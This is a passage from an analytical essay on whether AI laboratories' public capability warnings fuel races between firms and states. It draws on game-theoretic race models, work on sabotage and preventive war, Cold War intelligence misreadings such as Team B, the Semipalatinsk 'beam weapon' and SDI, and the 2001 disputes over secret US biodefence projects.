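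In the stable outcome, B speeds up after 60.6% of warnings. About 25 advanced laboratories and 17 others then warn, so B's belief that a warning came from an advanced laboratory is exactly 60%, and B does equally well whether or not it speeds up. Two laboratories with identical evidence can behave differently. If preparing a warning lowers a laboratory's payoff by 3, only the less advanced laboratory publishes one.

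A foreign analyst who collects published warnings has a biased sample, because laboratories choose which warnings to publish. In Ding's model, a voluntary warning is weaker evidence of progress than the same finding would be if the law required every laboratory to publish.

### Rewards and confidential reports

In the example, the defenders' response to a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival's pursuit raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce risk on balance as long as fewer than 75% of them lead to pursuit. A higher reward for publishing can raise that share above 75%, while a confidential channel can lower it.

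| Per 1,000 projects | Return of 4 | Return of 7 | Return of 4, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings from advanced laboratories | 25 | 47 | 29 |
| Public warnings from others | 17 | 30 | 20 |
| Confidential reports | none | none | 14 |
| B's belief that a laboratory issuing a public warning is advanced | 60% | 60.9% | 60% |
| Pursuit after a public warning | 60.6% | 100% | 8.3% |
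| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.0244 | +0.0767 | −0.1593 |

The changes in risk are small because few projects produce a warning. With no warnings at all, the overall chance of an accident in the example is 3.6%.

The reward could be a subsidy, legal protection or publicity. When it rises, more laboratories publish, and the number of advanced laboratories publishing grows proportionally faster. That would push B's belief above 60%, but B responds by speeding up more often, which deters enough advanced laboratories to bring the belief back to 60%. At a reward of 6, for example, there are 64 warnings instead of 42, and B speeds up after 91% of them, but its belief is still 60%. The belief rises only when the reward exceeds 6.6, at which point B already speeds up after every warning. An official who checked only that the warnings were accurate and came from the same mix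 of laboratories as before would miss that B was speeding up more often.

The exact 60% figure depends on having a single competitor with a single threshold. Ding also works through a version in which competitors have different costs, perhaps because some have spare computing power. In that version, the belief rises a little as the reward grows, but pursuit still increases.

If a laboratory's only gain from a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its decision to publish is reassuring, because it would stay silent unless it expected the repairs to outweigh the danger from pursuit. In the example, such unrewarded warnings lower accident risk by 0.0202 points. A modest subsidy roughly doubles the benefit, to 0.0394 points, by bringing out warnings that laboratories would have withheld, but any return above 4.95 makes warnings harmful on balance. If Altman was right that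 Anthropic's warning was good marketing, the publicity was an outside reward, and the decision to publish is less reassuring.

Advanced laboratories may also be able to report through a confidential channel. Ding supposes that this channel reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so a report lowers accident risk by 2 points instead of 3 and is worth 3.75 to the laboratory instead of 4. An advanced laboratory that reports confidentially therefore gives up 0.25 but avoids an expected loss of 3 times x. If x were above one twelfth (8.3%), every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, and B would have no reason to chase the remaining public warnings. Pursuit therefore settles at 8.3%, provided the channel does not leak.

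Real warnings usually contain more than proof of a hazard. Anthropic published summaries of its model's test scores alongside the warning, so OpenAI had little need to guess how capable the model was. A week later OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity access programme, but the programme had been running since February, and Ding accepts that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence that laboratories react to news of each other's progress. OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

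### When the rival is a state

Ding's competitor wants a share of a market and fears an accident that would hurt both firms. The model leaves out hostile intent because A cannot attack B. A government would have to consider what a rival state might do with the dangerous capability.

If the evidence shows that a model can break into power grids, a company has reason to be more careful with its own research. A government that fears attack has that reason too, but it may also want the same ability quickly, to find the flaws in its own grid or to threaten retaliation. If these motives cancelled out, h would be zero. Setting h to zero in Ding's example, with nothing else changed, cuts the threshold from 60% to 30%. At a return of 4, pursuit then follows every warning, and accident risk rises by about 0.027 points instead of falling by 0.024. These figures exclude any added risk of war.

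Fear of attack also makes it worthwhile to catch up even when the sender is less advanced, which further lowers the threshold for speeding up. A government that thinks hostile intent is likely will therefore speed up on weaker evidence of the sender's progress.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, show how a government might press on even when it takes the shared danger seriously. In their example, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading either to loss of control or to decisive Chinese military superiority. If American leaders consider those outcomes equally bad, they will build it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models states choosing whether to race or pause, represents this fear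 as a "winner's advantage" that runs from 0 (no advantage to coming first) to 1 (winner takes all). The model puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%.

Confidential reporting is also harder to rely on between states. An intelligence service might discover the reports and find the secrecy more alarming than a public warning. A rival country may run the same flawed software, and its defenders can't fix it if they never receive the report.

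### Does it help to know how far a rival has got?

Economists and political scientists have also modelled races in which each side can move faster by neglecting safety. In these models, a report of a rival's progress can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the race is and how much a small lead matters.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety always wins, then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. Enmity between teams also runs from 0 to 1. At 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

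With two teams, enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

- zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own;
- 33% if each knows only its own;
- 42% if each knows both.

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When both capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases the danger, but their model has an exception. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities vary only between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own. They also noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

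Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, questioned the assumption that the highest score always wins. They modeled two states competing for a military technology in a race that depends partly on luck, and defined the race's decisiveness as how much a lead matters compared with luck. When decisiveness is high, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge, as Armstrong and colleagues found for bitter rivals. When it is lower, public knowledge is safer, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, and even close rivals gain little by cutting safety. In their main example, the change comes at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning.

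Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 led the United States to hurry its own programme, to illustrate the danger of a close and public race. They contrast it with South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. The cases fit the model but hardly test it, since secrecy was only one of many differences between them.

For AI, these results depend on whether a small lead would be decisive, which nobody has measured. A government that expects the first superintelligence to settle everything will act as if even a small lead would be decisive, so news that a rival is level with it would be dangerous. If it expects AI to spread gradually through armies and economies, the same news should matter less. The response also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state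 that has fallen behind and is only moderately hostile to the leader doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise that work as finding that a wide gap raises risk between bitter enemies and lowers it between milder ones.

A state might also want to know whether its rival has slowed down, not just how far it has got. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that could agree to develop AI no faster than safety research advances. Each can hide its cheating until it releases its new model. If safety research advances at half the top speed of development and cheating stays hidden for six months, the firm that cheats gains a lead equal to three months of development at top speed. When the risk of disaster is low, firms race however quickly they could detect cheating. When the risk is very high, they can hold back even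 if cheating would stay hidden for a long time. Between these extremes, they can hold back only if they would detect cheating soon enough, so revealing internal progress before release makes restraint easier to sustain.

Seeing what a rival does can also tempt firms to delay stopping. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is permanent and each firm suspects that the other may never stop. A firm that will quickly learn when its rival stops loses little by carrying on until then, so both may carry on. When trust is moderate, increasing transparency can first rule out both firms stopping early, then make it possible again once detection is fast enough. The paper suggests that its models may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

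A system card is better evidence of how far a laboratory has got than of whether it is holding back.

There is little evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had paired participants repeatedly choose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the preregistered hypotheses, players were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

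The researchers reanalyzed data from 338 participants and found that people chose unsafe development more often after seeing their opponent do so. In the fullest statistical models, the odds nearly doubled. Falling behind seemed to have a similar effect, but that finding was less robust, even though it appears in the paper's title. The players were individuals rather than states, and nobody could attack them. Still, the experiment does suggest that seeing a rival take risks can matter more than knowing how large the risks are.

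### Sabotage and preventive war

Ding notes that if A's lead were impossible to overcome, news of it would discourage B from investing. Unlike a company, which can give up and find another market, a state can't leave the international system. If it loses hope of catching up, it may try to stop its rival instead.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to do this. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and so no state would dare to try. The authors list the measures in order of escalation:

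1. Spies read the developers' messages and study their facilities.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly damage the training data, the model or the chips.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy those sites.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that sabotaging an AI project is fairly easy, since large data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles and burying them would take years. The paper's threshold for an attack is subjective, in that a state should expect to lose its project if *any* rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. It warns that rumours alone could spark such fears.

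A safety report could give a rival state reason to sabotage an AI project in two ways. Strong test results might suggest that the other state is about to gain a decisive advantage. Evidence that the developer can't control its model might suggest that everyone is in danger, and Hendrycks and colleagues regard loss of control as another reason for sabotage. In Ding's model, by contrast, proof of a shared hazard makes the competitor more cautious about its own research.

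Hendrycks and colleagues want more transparency, so that states can tell a threatening project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. They also want rivals to agree in advance on what each step of escalation means. Even so, a state might not know whether it had been attacked, because training runs are unpredictable and can go wrong without any interference. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this would hide real sabotage. It could also lead a government to blame a rival for an ordinary failure.

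Katzke and Futerman extend the argument to preventive war, which a state starts to stop a threat before it matures. They consider what follows if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as people who want the United States to race for it believe. Superintelligence would then threaten the nuclear forces that Russia and China rely on to deter attack. Those states might strike American data centres or chip factories before the United States finished building it, hoping to keep the war limited. An American project could avoid a serious risk of this only if its rivals didn't grasp the importance of superintelligence, couldn't see how close the project was, or thought they had a good chance of winning the race themselves.

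Published evaluations could help remove the first two of these protections by drawing attention to the technology and showing how fast it is improving. They could strengthen the third if they persuaded a rival that it was nearly level. But the reasoning of Emery-Xu and colleagues implies that states have most reason to neglect safety when the race is close and the prize is decisive. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should agree not to build superintelligence. They compare the choice to a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it believes the other will hold back too.

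Several critics think preventive war is unlikely. Rendall and colleagues, drawing partly on work by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash at RAND and by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argue that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States, both nuclear-armed, going to war over activity that looks harmless. James Fearon also doubts that even superintelligence could easily overcome the measures states would take to protect their nuclear forces.

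The critics seem right that a report on a single dangerous capability is unlikely to provoke an attack. A government that attacked would risk nuclear war over one test result, when it could instead speed up its own programme or steal the model. Theft lets a lagging state keep up without attacking, so, as Katzke and Futerman point out, security good enough to prevent theft could make an attack more tempting. Covert sabotage is more plausible than open war, because the attacker can deny it and may expect a milder response.

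The reasons for doubt would weaken if the evidence changed. Rendall and colleagues think that a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this is especially likely if the rival's leading AIs were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace. A laboratory's report on how much of its own research it has automated could therefore worry a foreign government more than its models' scores on hacking tests. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories, more likely to end in war.

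## How did Cold War governments misread each other's research?

In models of signalling, governments draw sensible conclusions from what they read. Historians can check that assumption against the Soviet Union and the United States, because many of their secret files have since been opened. The earliest useful case dates from their alliance before the Cold War, when a Soviet physicist noticed that American journals no longer carried a kind of paper he expected to find.

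### The missing fission papers

Soviet physicists learned from foreign journals in February 1939 that uranium atoms could be split. The physicist Leo Szilard was already urging colleagues in the West to keep such results from Germany. Physics Today distinguishes this secrecy from scientists' ordinary caution in holding back results until they are ready to publish. Many physicists resisted at first, but open papers on uranium had disappeared by the middle of 1940, according to Boris Dyakov's history for the Ioffe Institute in St Petersburg (2013).

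In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. By 1942 the German invasion had all but ended Soviet nuclear research, and Flerov was an air force lieutenant. He looked through foreign journals and found nothing new on fission. Flerov, who knew the field well enough to notice the gap, concluded rightly that the Americans had a secret project, according to The New York Review of Books' review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*.

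Soviet nuclear research had stopped because the physicists had gone to do other war work. That was a less likely explanation for the American silence, because the papers had dried up well over a year before the United States entered the war. The withheld work was as important as Flerov suspected. It included the discovery of plutonium, which *Physical Review* published only in 1946, after an exchange of letters that APS News (2024) describes.

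In April 1942 Flerov wrote to Stalin to propose a meeting on nuclear research, warning that once the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work. It is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Dyakov records that one of Flerov's letters did reach Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of wartime science, who understood the subject because he had visited the Berlin laboratory where fission was discovered.

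Soviet intelligence already had much better evidence. In October 1941 a spy in London had supplied a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, but Moscow did nothing with it. Holloway gives two reasons in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recorded in 2018). The German army was approaching Moscow, and the security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected that the report was a plant because the agents' material was too good. Stalin ordered a small project only in September 1942, after news of German work had arrived by another route. When the physicist Igor Kurchatov read the British report that autumn, he judged that very good physicists had written it.

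The physicists' silence was weaker evidence than the stolen report because it didn't show how far the Americans had got, but it would have been harder to fake. A hostile service can plant one document more easily than it can persuade dozens of physicists to stop publishing. Neither clue set off a race, and Stalin turned the project into a crash programme only after Hiroshima. By 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people, many of them mining uranium.

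Flerov could draw a conclusion from American physicists' silence because they had published regularly before it. An AI laboratory that stopped reporting a test it had always reported would give foreign analysts a similar clue.

### Team B and the missing submarine detector

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, let outside experts write their own assessments of Soviet strength from the secret files that CIA analysts used. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet strategic aims and is usually called Team B. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives: An Alternative View*, accused the CIA of counting weapons while neglecting how Soviet leaders meant to use them. Team B thought the Soviets wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

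Part of Team B's report dealt with hunting submarines, which navies find mainly by sound. Team B knew that the Soviet Union had spent heavily on other methods, such as detecting the disturbance a submarine leaves in the water, but American intelligence had found no sign that any had produced a working system. Team B called this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviet navy might already have deployed such a system.

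Flerov also treated an absence as evidence, and his conclusion was right, so that kind of reasoning can't itself be the fault. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose an analyst starts with a 30% probability that an American bomb project existed in 1942, and the same for a Soviet submarine detector in 1976.

- A bomb project would probably silence the journals, say with a chance of 80%. Without one, the chance of such a silence might be 20%. Finding the journals silent raises the analyst's belief from 30% to about 63%.
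- If the Soviet navy had a working detector, American intelligence might still miss it 40% of the time. If it had none, intelligence would find nothing 100% of the time. Finding nothing lowers the analyst's belief from 30% to about 15%.

Even if the Soviet navy could have hidden a detector perfectly, finding no sign of one would have left the estimate at 30%, not raised it. Team B's best evidence was the Soviet spending, which did show that Moscow wanted a detector. But a government can spend heavily on research that fails, as the United States had done in its own attempts to build one.

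The Soviet navy did research wake detection and fitted some of its attack submarines with sensors for following wakes, but no evidence has emerged that it could reliably find American missile submarines at sea. Team B also expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as it had. Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote the fullest critical history of the episode, found that most of Team B's specific claims about weapons were wrong. Pipes replied to such critics that the panel's main subject was Soviet thinking, and that Soviet military writing did treat nuclear war as something to prepare to win. The CIA had underestimated the Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s, so there was good reason to want a second opinion.

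Team B's conclusions reached the press within weeks. Opponents of détente used them to argue for more military spending, and several panel members later served in the Reagan administration. The CIA's own estimate that year was more pessimistic than earlier ones, although historians disagree about how much Team B influenced it.

### The beam weapon that was a rocket engine

Major General George Keegan, the head of US Air Force intelligence, had spent several years trying to convince the CIA that the Soviet Union was developing a particle-beam weapon. Such a weapon would destroy incoming warheads with a stream of atomic particles travelling at close to the speed of light. Keegan retired in January 1977 and took his case to the public. That May, an editorial in the trade magazine Aviation Week (1977) said that a Soviet "technical breakthrough" might soon neutralise the entire American ballistic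 missile force. The New York Times (1977) reported the claim the next day, describing the magazine as well informed on weapons.

*Article on Soviet Beam Weapons* (Robinson, 1977), the magazine's detailed account, lists the sources of the evidence. Satellites had photographed an unusual site about 35 miles south of Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Central Asia, and detected large releases of hydrogen. Air Force analysts had also read Soviet papers on high-energy physics and talked to scientists who visited Soviet laboratories.

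Keegan's young physicists used the open papers to answer objections from a panel of scientific advisers, who had said that nobody could generate, store or transmit enough power, or keep the beam stable. The physicists looked for signs that Soviet researchers had overcome each obstacle. They found papers on explosive power generators and on storing energy in pressurised water. They also found laboratory equipment that they thought could be scaled up to inject electrons into an accelerator.

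But showing that somebody has worked on each part of a machine doesn't show that anyone is building the machine. The chance of error also grows with every step. If seven independent steps each had an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all seven were right would be only 21%. Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency and a member of Team B, made much the same objection, saying that one worst-case analysis might be right, but a conclusion that depended on a group of them never would be.

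The site turned out to be a test centre for nuclear rocket engines, which heat hydrogen in a reactor and expel it to produce thrust. Foreign visitors toured it in September 1992, and Pike then matched Keegan's evidence to the real equipment in *The Death-Beam Gap* (1992).

| What the Americans observed | What Keegan's side thought it was | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A building 700 feet long, reportedly with concrete walls 10 feet thick | The accelerator and its power supply | A hall for testing reactors |
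| Steel segments for underground spheres about 18 metres across | Chambers to capture the energy of nuclear explosions | Tanks for liquid hydrogen |
| Railway tank cars of liquid hydrogen | Supplies for cooling and pumping out the beam tubes | Deliveries for those tanks |
| Rings of sensors around the site | Instruments for tracking the beam | Radiation monitors |
| Large hydrogen flames | Gas released by beam tests | Rocket reactors running in the open air |

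NTI's *Baykal-1 (Baikal) Research Reactor Complex* likewise describes the complex as having been set up to test fuel for experimental nuclear rocket engines.

Robinson reports that sceptical physicists and CIA advisers put forward about 20 explanations, including a ramjet test site and a test site for commercial reactors. The Air Force convinced itself that each one was wrong. The sceptics came close to the answer, a nuclear rocket, but Pike found no sign that anyone suggested it. The United States had already cancelled its own nuclear rocket programme, the Soviet Union had announced none, and nobody could see what mission such a rocket would serve. Soviet staff also made the error easier by scheduling reactor tests for times when American imaging satellites would not be overhead.

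Keegan's supporters had some reason to distrust the experts. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, told the Senate that a 3,000-mile rocket was impossible for the time being, and the Soviet Union was testing one within about a dozen years. The suspicion about Soviet energy weapons also had some basis. Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, describes an extensive Soviet programme to develop lasers for missile defence, which ended in 1978 after failing to reach the power needed to destroy warheads. Pike adds that researchers at Semipalatinsk used one of the reactors to test an idea for a laser. The Soviet Union was therefore interested in such weapons, but the claims about a breakthrough and the purpose of the site were false.

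President Carter, the defence secretary, the CIA and the acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency all publicly rejected the story. Pike argues that the uproar nevertheless gave the administration the political impetus to expand American work on energy weapons, with a chemical laser in 1978, a targeting system in 1979 and large optics in 1980. The timing is consistent with his argument but doesn't prove it. The armed services were already developing lasers, and Pike was a prominent critic of such programmes.

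An American visitor in 1992 heard that young Russian scientists in the 1980s had been thrilled to be posted to Semipalatinsk, because Western reports had led them to expect work on "Keegan's beam", and were then disappointed to find that it didn't exist.

### Moscow reads Star Wars

The American laser projects later became the basis for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. President Reagan proposed it in a speech on March 23, 1983, as research into a shield against Soviet missiles. Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate.

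The accusation rested on a sound argument. A leaky missile shield would be little use against a full Soviet attack, but it might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. American intelligence analysts applied the same reasoning to Soviet missile defences in an estimate for 1983. New American missiles were also about to arrive in Europe, a short flight from Soviet territory. Reagan may well have wanted only a shield, but Soviet planners had to consider what a later president could do with it.

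Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* points out that most histories of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence plan, have relied on American sources. Podvig instead used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a defence industry adviser in the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee. These papers show that the Soviet government was much less alarmed in private than in its public statements. The commission that oversaw the Soviet arms industry met about 20 times in the third quarter of 1983, but never on a subject that could be linked to SDI. Soviet leaders had little idea of the plan's scale until 1985.

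Soviet officials responded faster to hardware. In November 1984 the United States tested, for the second time, a missile that a fighter aircraft could launch at a satellite, which was not part of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Two weeks later the Soviet government approved a similar weapon, called Kontakt.

A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov examined the technology behind SDI and concluded that prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. This should have been reassuring, but the defence industry wanted contracts, and the experts had also recommended continuing research. On July 15, 1985 the government approved two huge programmes:

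- D-20 covered defences on the ground, including the system that protected Moscow and shorter-range interceptors for missile silos.
- SK-1000 covered space, including anti-satellite weapons and research into lasers. The industry also put almost every Soviet launcher and satellite project into it, apparently to secure their funding.

Few of the Soviet projects on the list were new, most of the exotic ones were still paper studies, and nobody had committed to deploying a shield. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case it was needed, but an American spy who obtained the list would have concluded that the Soviets were building their own Star Wars.

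The best-known project was Skif, which dated from 1976 and was meant to attack satellites with a laser from orbit. It still lacked a suitable laser when, after the 1985 decision, engineers hurried to build a mock-up. By the time the mock-up was ready, Mikhail Gorbachev was campaigning against weapons in space, and officials had begun to worry about how the launch would look. In February 1987 they cancelled the experiments that resembled weapons tests. The Politburo approved the launch at the last moment, and on May 15 a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. Podvig thinks the failure probably spared Moscow a diplomatic setback.

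The Soviet government came to discount SDI in stages. In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep cuts in nuclear weapons at Reykjavik, but the talks collapsed over limits on SDI. Two days later the Politburo asked for faster work on ways to defeat a missile shield. By July 1987 Soviet planners had a detailed set of measures that relied mostly on existing technology. Missiles could burn their engines for less time, rotate so that a laser couldn't heat one spot, and release decoys, while cheap interceptors attacked the American satellites. The Soviet Union never made the planned changes to its missiles, because knowing that they would be available was enough. Later that year Soviet negotiators effectively stopped making arms cuts depend on SDI.

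Moscow's worries eased once Soviet engineers had enough technical detail about the planned American systems to see the shield's weaknesses and work out how to beat it, not because Washington called the research defensive. Velikhov and other Soviet scientists had also discussed the technology with American colleagues and published their own reports, which probably reached similar conclusions to the secret one.

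When talks opened in March 1985, Soviet negotiators also proposed that a ban on space weapons should cover scientific research. The CIA's 1986 *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities* describes evidence that they came to see this demand as politically ineffective, since the existing treaty on missile defence did not prohibit research.

Some writers credit SDI with forcing the Soviet Union to make concessions because it couldn't afford to compete. They can point to the sweeping arms cuts that Gorbachev offered at Reykjavik in return for limits on the programme. Podvig answers that the Soviet leadership already wanted those cuts and saw SDI as an obstacle to them, and that the Soviet response added little to military spending. His evidence comes largely from one official's papers, which may miss what generals or Gorbachev's closest advisers feared. But the detailed record of the weapons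 programmes shows that investment in missiles continued. One weapon proposed for beating the shield, a warhead that glides through the atmosphere, flew twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in 2004, more than a decade after SDI ended without deploying a shield.

### Able Archer: an exercise rather than research

Soviet officials had years to study SDI, but a military exercise can leave a rival only hours to interpret it, because preparations for an exercise may look like preparations for war. During the Able Archer exercise of November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO staffs practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence already had a programme, RYaN, for collecting possible signs of a surprise attack. The KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky later said that officers in London sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them.

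In May 1984, American intelligence judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews the intelligence agencies' work, disagreed in a secret 1990 report, *The Soviet "War Scare"*. The board concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". Its evidence included an unusual alert of Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland.

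The historian Simon Miles rejects that account in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Using records from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, Miles argues that Soviet intelligence knew Able Archer was an exercise, that RYaN was still rudimentary and that Soviet leaders did not panic. Documents the US government released in 2021 strengthened the evidence that some Soviet aircraft in East Germany had been loaded with nuclear bombs. Both findings can be true, since commanders may put aircraft on alert as a precaution without their leaders expecting an attack. The evidence for the alert is much stronger than the evidence that Soviet leaders were afraid.

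The American response probably mattered too. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, learned of the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness. The review board later concluded that his advice was fortunate, but that he gave it without full knowledge of the danger.

### Why some readings prevailed, and which ones historians remember

In both countries, an interpretation of the other side's research could influence policy even when the best-qualified experts doubted it. CIA advisers rejected the beam weapon claim and Velikhov's commission doubted that space lasers would work soon, yet funding for related research grew in both countries. Soviet design bureaus wanted contracts and American hawks wanted a larger defence budget, so a frightening account of the other side was useful to both. Flerov read the evidence correctly, but he was a junior officer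 with no agency behind him, and his warning had little visible effect.

Analysts also tended to judge the rival by their own country's experience. Some American physicists doubted the beam weapon because their own project, Seesaw, had failed. They were right about the weapon, but the same habit may have kept them from considering a nuclear rocket, which their country had abandoned. The spiral model, in which rivals mistake fear for aggression, fits parts of the SDI story but not Semipalatinsk, where the main error was about what the buildings were for.

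These cases don't show how often governments misread research. Historians write about alarms that changed budgets or might have led to war, and rarely about physics papers that a foreign analyst read, understood and filed. One American physicist told Robinson that the two countries had exchanged high-energy physics openly for 15 years, with few laboratories closed to visitors. Most of those papers and visits evidently caused no trouble. The famous misreadings would suggest that alarm is common if they came from a few dozen suspicious publications, or rare if they came from tens of thousands, but no one has counted how many there were.

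The record may also leave out mistakes. Pike could identify the equipment at Semipalatinsk because the Soviet Union had collapsed and foreigners could walk around the site. Podvig could trace the reply to SDI because one official had kept copies of secret documents that ended up in a Californian archive. Other estimates from the same years may be just as wrong, but nobody has been able to check them.

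## What does the dispute over biodefence research show?

Biodefence researchers sometimes build part of a biological weapon, or imitate one, to find out how dangerous it would be in an enemy's hands. Of the older fields, this one most resembles testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, and both use the term "red teaming". The public summary of a 2004 White House directive on biodefence promised "Red Teaming efforts". Tucker explains in *Biological Threat Assessment* that these could range from writing scenarios to creating new pathogens in a laboratory.

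Biodefence is also subject to a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. It bans states from developing, making or keeping biological weapons but allows them to work on vaccines and other protection. It doesn't define defensive research, and it has no inspectors.

### Three secret projects

In 1995 Russian scientists told a conference in Britain that they had moved genes from a food-poisoning bacterium into anthrax. They published the work two years later, reporting that the new strain resisted Russia's anthrax vaccine in hamsters. They described it as peaceful research into what would happen if two microbes that live side by side in nature crossed. The article alarmed the Pentagon, which had just decided to vaccinate American soldiers against anthrax. American officials asked for a sample to test their own vaccine, but by 2001 Russia had not sent one, and American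 intelligence agencies were planning to make the strain themselves.

On September 4, 2001, Miller, Engelberg and Broad revealed that plan and two other secret projects in a New York Times article, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*.

| Project | What the Americans did | Reason they gave | Why it looked offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision (CIA, 1997–2000) | Built a copy of a Soviet bomblet, without a fuse, and tested how it spread harmless stand-ins for germs | At least one country was reportedly trying to buy such bomblets | The treaty bans devices designed to spread germs |
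| Bacchus (Pentagon, 1999–2000) | Assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts and made about two pounds of a harmless stand-in | To learn whether terrorists could do this unnoticed, and what traces they would leave | With anthrax in its tanks, the factory could have supplied a deadly attack |
| Jefferson (Defense Intelligence Agency, anthrax plan from 2001) | Planned to recreate the Russian strain | To test the vaccine given to soldiers | It would produce a germ that might defeat a vaccine |

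The Pentagon had not told the White House about the germ factory. Some former Clinton officials admitted to Miller and colleagues that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done all three things.

At the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001) that day, the spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said that the less America's enemies knew about its defences, the better. When reporters pressed her, she conceded that the details already published had not harmed the work. She said the Americans had not yet made the new anthrax but intended to after further legal review, though some later accounts imply that they had already made it. Milton Leitenberg, a specialist on biological weapons, reports in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* that the Pentagon gave final approval that October.

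The bomblet caused the sharpest legal disagreement. The treaty allows germs in types and quantities that serve a protective or peaceful purpose, so a small amount of modified anthrax might be acceptable. But a separate clause bans equipment "designed" to use germs for hostile purposes. Enemark argues in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that "designed" refers to how an object works, whatever its owner intends. A rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. Lawyers at the CIA and the White House had concluded that the project was defensive and therefore legal. James Leonard, who led the American team that negotiated the treaty, called the research "foolish, but not illegal" when the story broke. He has also argued that the negotiators never meant to let states build delivery devices for defence.

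Foreign governments said little in public. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* quotes a European official who feared that other countries would now find it easier to pass off suspect work as biodefence. The terrorist attacks of September 11 soon overshadowed the story. Leonard told Brugger that arguable violations rarely become big issues unless some government takes them up "for rather extraneous reasons".

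### Is it worth building the threat?

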